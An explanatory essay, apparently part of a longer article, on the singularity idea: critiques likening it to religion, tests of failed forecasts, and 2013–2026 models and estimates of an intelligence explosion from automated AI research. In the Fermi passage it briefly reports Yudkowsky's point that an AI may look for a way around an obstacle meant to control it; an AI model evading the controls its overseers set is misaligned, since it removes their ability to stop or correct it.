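He also classifies transhumanism, the belief that people can use technology to overcome the limits of their bodies and minds, as a religious movement. He borrows a very broad definition of religion, which includes any attempt to work out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. The definition covers anyone who thinks hard about machines smarter than people, including those who conclude that such machines are impossible.

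### Gebru and Torres

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres published a broader version of the charge, too late to have influenced the change of vocabulary. They treat singularitarianism as one of seven linked ideologies, which they call TESCREAL after their initials. The others are transhumanism, Extropianism, cosmism (a vision of transformed minds spreading through the universe), the Rationalism of the LessWrong community, effective altruism (a movement to do as much good as possible, using evidence and calculation) and longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter enormously).

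Gebru and Torres argue that this bundle motivates the race to build artificial general intelligence, and that its values come from the British and American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they believe that racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes survive in the TESCREAL movement, and that its members use the language of "safety" to avoid being held to account.

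Torres makes the religious comparison most directly in an earlier solo article for Truthdig, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. In this account, twentieth-century atheists who missed the hope that religion offers invented a secular replacement. It promises eternal life, and because its followers don't believe God exists, they plan to build one. Torres compares an AI that turned on its makers to a demon.

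Torres has good evidence that the groups overlap. The same people often moved from one to the next, and Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two organisations that study existential risk, was also an early investor in DeepMind. It is harder to show that the ideas drive the industry. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google also want profits, and a company that expected to earn a fortune from AI would build it even if it had no interest in immortality.

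Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, agrees that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they rarely notice, for example that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon be very strange. Brennan compares this to Republicans and Democrats both taking elections for granted. But someone can worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle the galaxy, and Brennan complains that Torres writes as if anyone who accepts one of the seven TESCREAL ideas accepts them all. Torres's definition encourages this because it counts anybody linked to more than one of them, which would probably include a person who reads LessWrong and gives to charities that effective altruists recommend.

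Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human survival within 30 years. That seems right about priorities, but it doesn't answer the complaint about discrimination. That complaint depends on how AI companies and their systems treat people now, and it could be justified even if every forecast of superintelligence were correct.

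### Does the resemblance count against the forecast?

A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. A critic of Good's argument about machines that design better machines has to show that one of its premises is false or doubtful, and the conclusion's resemblance to the Book of Revelation does not show that.

In a later essay, *Engineering Prophecies*, however, Geraci says the parallels do cast doubt on the forecasts, because no apocalyptic vision has ever come true. He adds that Kurzweil and Moravec at least have something to measure, whereas a prophet has only a vision. The forecasts can also be compared with enthusiasts' predictions of machines that sceptics ridiculed, some of which were later built. Arguments about superintelligence have something in common with both groups, so the record of failed apocalypses is a reason to check them carefully, but not much more.

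The Singularity Institute could also reply that it did not promise anyone would be saved. In its 2012 newsletter, it warned that advanced AI might displace human civilisation without intending any harm, by using up the carbon, oxygen or space that people need. The institute claimed to have argued since its founding in 2000 that self-improving AI was an existential risk. That account is flattering, because its founders had at first been in a hurry to build one. But by 2012 its view no longer matched the last row of the table, because it held that a good outcome was not guaranteed and that believing in the singularity would not protect anybody.

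Critics don't find this reassuring. Apocalyptic books are full of destruction, and Torres's scheme includes the demon as well as the god. Religion News Service quotes the science writer Adam Becker, who argues that people who predict that superintelligence will destroy humanity "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve every problem. He may be right about the publicity, but a warning can be correct even if it helps to sell a product.

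One resemblance remains after the institute's reply. Torres quotes Muehlhauser as saying that mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers must save the world. People who see themselves in that role have a strong motive to avoid discovering that the danger is imaginary, even if they gain nothing else from believing in it.

### Failed dates and other tests

If the singularity is a forecast, people who believe in it should treat a missed date as evidence against the reasoning behind it. Religious movements have often reinterpreted the failed prediction instead. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When nothing happened, some of them decided that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven, a claim that nobody could test.

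By this test, believers in the singularity differ a good deal. When computing fell behind his forecasts, Kurzweil kept his date of 2029 and lowered his estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain. His response was uncomfortably like that of Miller's followers. Yudkowsky, by contrast, publicly called his early plans a dangerous mistake. A sceptic could reply that Yudkowsky still expected superintelligence and gave up only the belief that it would turn out well.

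Another test is whether predicted dates change in response to evidence. Bostrom observed in 2014 that since the 1940s people had often predicted intelligent machines in about twenty years, so the expected date had receded by a year every year. He suspected that forecasters like twenty years because it is near enough to attract attention but far enough away that they may have retired before anyone can prove them wrong. If that pattern had continued, people would now be predicting the mid-2040s. Most of the current forecasts are earlier, so the date has stopped receding. This suggests that forecasters are responding to what AI can do, though excitement can also lead them to predict earlier dates.

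If the wish to escape death drives the forecasts, people should tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in 95 predictions, and the institute's newsletter reported that they hadn't found it. They did find a cluster of predictions 15 to 25 years ahead, in line with Bostrom's observation. But according to a notice now on the newsletter, a dataset error affects the findings, so neither side can rely on the test until somebody repeats it.

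Better evidence will come by the end of 2030, when Vinge's window closes. Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test is due by 2029. If no machine has met their original descriptions by then, their supporters can either admit that the forecasts failed or claim that the singularity has happened in a way nobody can measure.

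## Measuring the intelligence explosion, 2013 to 2026

From 2013, a few researchers looked for quantities that might show in advance whether an intelligence explosion was possible, such as how much faster research goes when twice as many researchers work on it. They needed evidence other than missed dates, which show that a forecast was wrong only when it is too late to prepare for anything else. Of the predictions called a singularity, the intelligence explosion may be the easiest to study this way, because it describes a feedback loop whose strength and duration researchers can try to measure.

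### Fermi's pile and the returns on thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much intelligence a mind can gain by using the intelligence it already has. An AI might use its abilities to get more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, each of which would make it more capable. Good had assumed that such efforts would keep producing gains, but Yudkowsky treated the rate of return as an unknown that evidence might narrow down.

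He had compared the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction in 2007, and now worked through a real one. On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi tested a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago. His team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in small steps, and after each step the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the number would keep climbing. Each neutron now led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, so the number doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

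The pile was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appeared after a delay. Without them, each neutron would have led to 0.9946 others and the reaction would have died out. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 immediate ones, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times faster than it did. The speed of a loop therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on the loop's strength.

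Yudkowsky described three possible cases for AI:

- In a "fizzle", returns grow only with the logarithm of the effort. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gets about 6.9 back, and if it invests those as well, the return rises by less than 0.01.
- In a "combustion", AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually as machines do more of the thinking. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
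- In an "explosion", one AI reinvests its gains quickly, by rewriting its own software or getting hold of more computers, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

Yudkowsky's argument for the explosion relied partly on evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from earlier hominids to *Homo erectus*, so better minds don't seem to need exponentially more design work. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified". The argument also concerns how hard it was for natural selection to improve brains, and engineers may find software easier or harder to improve. He had a better reason for distrusting economic history as a guide, which was that people have reinvested their discoveries in farms, factories and laboratories but have never used them to make their own neurons faster.

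Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curve of returns, so that people could use the history of chips, chess programs or brains to rule some of the curves out. He didn't expect anyone to calculate when an explosion would begin, because nobody understood minds as well as Fermi understood uranium. He also saw that the comparison fails in one respect, because an AI may look for a way around an obstacle, while uranium does not push the control rod back out.

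### Three loops with different delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI improves. The last column of the table gives rough guesses of how much each loop could multiply effective computing power, which combines the number and quality of chips with the efficiency of software.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone accelerates | Room for growth |
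|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | A trillion times |
| Chip technology | Research on chip design and manufacture | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | A million times |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Years to build factories | 80% | 100,000 times, using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies have plenty of data about their own work, while chip production needs capable robots. If the software loop is strong enough by itself, the result is a software explosion. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chips, and a full-stack explosion needs more factories as well. Leaving aside regulation and war, Forethought puts the chance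 of acceleration at about 50% from the software loop alone, 75% with chip technology added, and 90% with all three loops.

So the most sudden kind of explosion is also the least certain. The full-stack kind is more likely because, in physical production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design makes output more than double. But each round would take years at first, so people would have much longer to react.

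The chip industry's record is encouraging for the middle loop. Forethought estimates that each doubling of hardware research has produced roughly five doublings in computing per dollar. Thorstad used figures for Moore's law as evidence of diminishing returns, but they imply about the same ratio. Some of the extra research money paid for equipment, however, so the return on thinking alone must be lower.

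The trillionfold figure for software is mostly guesswork. Forethought assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will take 100,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would therefore give a 100,000-fold gain, and surpassing it would multiply that by a further ten million. On recent trends, a trillionfold gain would produce about four more advances as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

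The type of explosion also affects who would gain power. A software explosion would favour the owners of the best algorithms and the most chips, probably in the United States. An AI-technology explosion would give Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands a larger role, because their companies supply the chip industry. A full-stack explosion might depend heavily on countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. One type can also follow another. In one scenario, software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and slower growth based on chips takes over later.

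### Where the threshold lies

Economists have a standard way to describe how research speeds up or slows down, and several groups have adapted it to the software loop. Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a fixed set of chips, and let E be the number of researchers, human or artificial. Then

growth rate of S = c × E^λ / S^β

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

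Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. E is then proportional to S, and the formula becomes, with a new constant,

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. If β is 0.5, each doubling of S makes further progress 41% harder. With λ at 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes research 52% faster, which outweighs the added difficulty, so each doubling of S takes 0.93 times as long as the last. With λ at 0.4, research is only 32% faster, and each doubling of S takes 1.07 times as long as the last.

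The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly better software doubles the efficiency of AI training.

| | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth doubling, compared with the first | 0.54 times as long | 1.87 times as long |
| Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) | 2.8 years | 5.2 years |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | 5.6 years | No finite time |

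Only one of the two columns contains a mathematical singularity, but they are hard to tell apart for the first few years. Even below the threshold, software improves a thousandfold in just over five years.

Automation could also bring a large jump at the start, whatever happens to the loop afterwards. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) estimates how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, a token being a short piece of text, often a single word. An AI uses about 500,000 tokens on research that would take a person a day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ only thousands.

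If automation multiplied the research workforce by 1,000, research would go about 16 times faster even with λ at 0.4. The thousandfold gain in the table would take four months instead of five years. The loop would still be too weak to sustain itself, and the pace would have halved by the end of the four months. But society would already have a lot to cope with, so the threshold matters less in the short run than one would think from the debate about it.

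This calculation assumes that λ stays the same when the number of researchers rises a thousandfold, which nobody has tested. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, predicts that λ won't stay the same. It argues that as a company applies more agents and computing power to a problem, more of the work is repetition, so progress will be closer to linear than exponential. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, economists have checked these formulas only against growth of a few per cent a year.

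### Published estimates

Researchers often report the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. The loop accelerates when the ratio is above 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the ratio from the history of three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals were wide, and two of the three extended below 1, in one case to 0.38. Forethought cites another estimate, with a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

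Chan and colleagues average the three central estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. At these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

This result has received a lot of attention, but it is less robust than it looks. Under the same assumptions, the formula reaches infinity less than two months later, so the five-week figure comes from near the point where the formula must break down. The λ value of 1.40 is also odd. It implies that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but the usual theory puts λ at 1 or less. With λ at 1 and β unchanged, the loop would fall just short of the threshold.

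The most likely explanation is that AI companies were also buying many more chips during the period the data cover. If some of the progress came from extra computing power, the estimates overstate the researchers' contribution. The data also count only people who published papers in each field as researchers, which may miss useful work in neighbouring fields. Other errors go in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements that engineers make after a model's main training, and they treat a cleverer AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although a million mediocre mathematicians might not replace one great one.

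*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises a more basic problem with S. More efficient software lets a company run more copies of the same AI, but it doesn't make any copy more intelligent. The formula therefore describes an explosion in the supply of labour. This may be a lower limit, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter, but nobody has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence itself.

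### Experiments take chips and time

AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. Suppose that a useful test takes 1% as much computing power as training a leading model, and that a company's stock of chips is fixed. If the software becomes ten times as efficient, a test of a given size needs less computing power, but the company will use the same efficiency to train a more ambitious model, and the tests have to grow to match it. The number of useful tests stays the same while the number of AI researchers multiplies, so most of them spend their time waiting to run a test.

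If small tests are enough, this bottleneck disappears. Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from small ones. But the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, brings large gains only at high levels of computing power, and fairly small ones at low levels, so a company that tested ideas only on small models might have underestimated it. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if tests have to grow along with the largest models, and nobody knows whether they do.

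Training time is another limit. At ten times today's pace, efficiency would double about every two weeks. If training a model still took three months, each model would have to be about 100 times as efficient as the one before to keep that pace. Companies can ease this limit by improving finished models, which is much faster than training new ones, but it is unclear how large those improvements can be.

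*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time for one round of the improvement loop the generation time. It ranges from seconds for an AI rewriting the software tools around itself to decades for a new method of printing chips. Growth would speed up while automation shortened the rounds, then stay exponential at a fast rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off. On this account, an explosion is a transition from one steady pace to a much faster one. The paper suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times.

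Some tasks may also be hard to automate, and a few slow ones can hold up all the others, as Thorstad argued. Training data could run short too, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Companies increasingly let models learn from their own attempts at problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. AI research has many tasks of this kind, but biology has fewer, because experiments on living things are slow and their results are often unclear.

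### Two readings of September 2026

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, Clark of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. They think AI could automate most AI research within a few years, and that an intelligence explosion might follow.

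Some of the most striking evidence comes from Anthropic. AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

Neither figure measures how much faster research is going. The share of code shows who wrote it, and when code becomes easier to produce, companies write more of it, including code they could have done without. The 26% figure is closer to a measure of research speed. If AI did that part of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would take 74% as long, so research would go about 35% faster. AI also helps with the remaining work, which could raise the gain. Even so, 26% is a long way from the full automation that the threshold calculation assumes. The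 share can't double twice more without exceeding 100%, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate.

The other main evidence is the length of the tasks AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this length by how long the tasks take people. The length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people several months. But METR's longest tasks take a person 16 hours, so the forecast goes far beyond anything METR has measured. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

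A day earlier, the novelist and technology writer Naam (2026) had reached a very different conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He calculated that the loop is too weak by a factor of about five to ten to sustain itself, and a runaway would require an even stronger loop. Naam has been optimistic about technology before, predicting the boom in solar power years in advance, and he expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. But he argues that real research is harder than the benchmarks, that impressive gains on paper bring sharply diminishing returns in practice, and that companies have to spend exponentially more just to maintain the pace of progress. He thinks better AI may be necessary to keep that progress from slowing.

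Chan and colleagues agree with Naam that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold, though they believe the newest systems are getting close. The two sides disagree about how far away the threshold is and whether full automation would be enough to cross it. Naam admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Both sides ask for better data.

### Why the forecasts differ

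Much of the gap probably comes from how people divide the credit for past progress. A company might triple its research staff, use 30 times as much computing power for experiments, and make its software ten times as efficient over the same period. If the staff deserve the credit for the efficiency gain, the returns to research are high and millions of AI researchers would transform the field, but if the experiments do, those researchers would mostly compete for the same chips. Historical data can't separate the two explanations well because staff and computing power grew together.

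A company could separate them by giving research teams of different sizes the same computing power and comparing their results. Ho and Whitfill titled their analysis *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Short of such an experiment, Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. GovAI's summary of their paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, also mentions a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities. To enforce one, governments would have to agree on a measure of capability, and researchers have not agreed on one.

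The choice of measure affects whether progress appears to be accelerating. Naam sees no sign of a runaway acceleration, while METR's doubling time has shrunk by more than half. Both may be right, because a quantity can grow faster than exponentially while its logarithm does not, and many test scores behave more like logarithms.

Forecasters weigh this evidence very differently. The AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, judged in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. Previously, even the group's forecaster who expected this soonest had given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65% in the update.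 On LessWrong, jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, summarised the new view as an intelligence explosion starting in 2027.

The revision relied mainly on one estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one company. This estimate is more relevant than a benchmark, but a large error in it would undermine most of the revision.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. He differs from the AI Futures Project less than those dates suggest. Erdil is a sceptic in this debate, but even a 20% chance within about two years is enough to justify a good deal of preparation.

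Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question whether the speed of AI research is the right quantity to track. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from 10 November, they accept that AI is transformative and may automate AI research. But they see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, and they expect people and organisations to determine how quickly AI has effects. A hospital or a court has to change its rules, train its staff and decide who is liable, and a more capable model can do only some of this work.

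Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It estimates that the cognitive work AI can do is growing more than twentyfold a year, and predicts a century of technological progress in a decade even on conservative assumptions. But slow institutions don't necessarily make fast AI safer. Chan and colleagues give the example of engineered viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while a vaccine has to go through factories and clinics before it reaches patients. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right about institutions, slow institutions will delay some of AI's benefits but not all of its dangers. This may be why the three urge governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

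The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that the explosion deserves so much attention. In his introduction to the essay, he wrote that the AI of 2040 "is going to look godlike" with or without one. By November, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) had grown more sceptical that it was the right thing to argue about. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind. They estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even without a feedback loop. The explosion still matters to anyone deciding how much time is left to prepare.

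### From "in the singularity" to its eve

The people running AI companies have brought back the word "singularity", which researchers had dropped. In June 2025 Altman wrote in an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" that humanity was already past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. Calling it gentle was a departure from Vinge, who had expected the singularity to end the human era.

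In July 2026 Altman went further and said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity". The ABC News reporter explained the word as the point at which AI can improve itself. In the remarks quoted in the article, Altman does not define it and says only that people are now living through something he and his colleagues used to talk about, not very seriously, over lunch.

On another podcast, released on 6 December, Altman said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". If he meant the same thing by the word each time, his claims have moved backwards, from past the event horizon to inside the singularity to just before it. But the rest of the interview suggests that he had a later threshold in mind. According to Sanders, Altman was not very confident that people could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without something going wrong. He wanted governments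 to limit how far AI could surpass people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". The point where that stops being possible is Vinge's event horizon, which Altman now hopes not to cross.

Whether the singularity has arrived depends on which of these thresholds a speaker means:

| Possible threshold | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI does a substantial share of AI research | Passed |
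| AI does AI research without people | Not reached |
| The software loop accelerates without more people or chips | Not reached in September, according to both Naam and Chan and colleagues |
| AI surpasses the best people in nearly every field | Not reached |
| The economy grows by more than 20% a year, as in Nordhaus's definition | Not reached; the world economy grows by about 3% |

Altman's remark in July fits the top row, and his remark in December fits any of the next three. The December remark doesn't fit Nordhaus's definition, because Altman expects AI to make things so cheap that measured output may fall while people live much better. Clark told readers in October that the singularity was in its early stages. He may also have meant this in the top row's sense, since he had just co-written a paper that treats the explosion as a future possibility.

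Genewein and colleagues note that people now commonly use "Singularity" for the result of any rapid takeoff, even if growth is only exponential and never becomes infinite. With such a loose definition, writers can publish opposite headlines about the same machines. In the same month as Clark's remark, the economist Quiggin (2026) wrote in *The Singularity has been postponed* that superhuman AI was 20 years away, "like fusion power", and reprinted his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. Altman, who had announced that the Singularity was imminent, gave no date for it and told his interviewers that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029.
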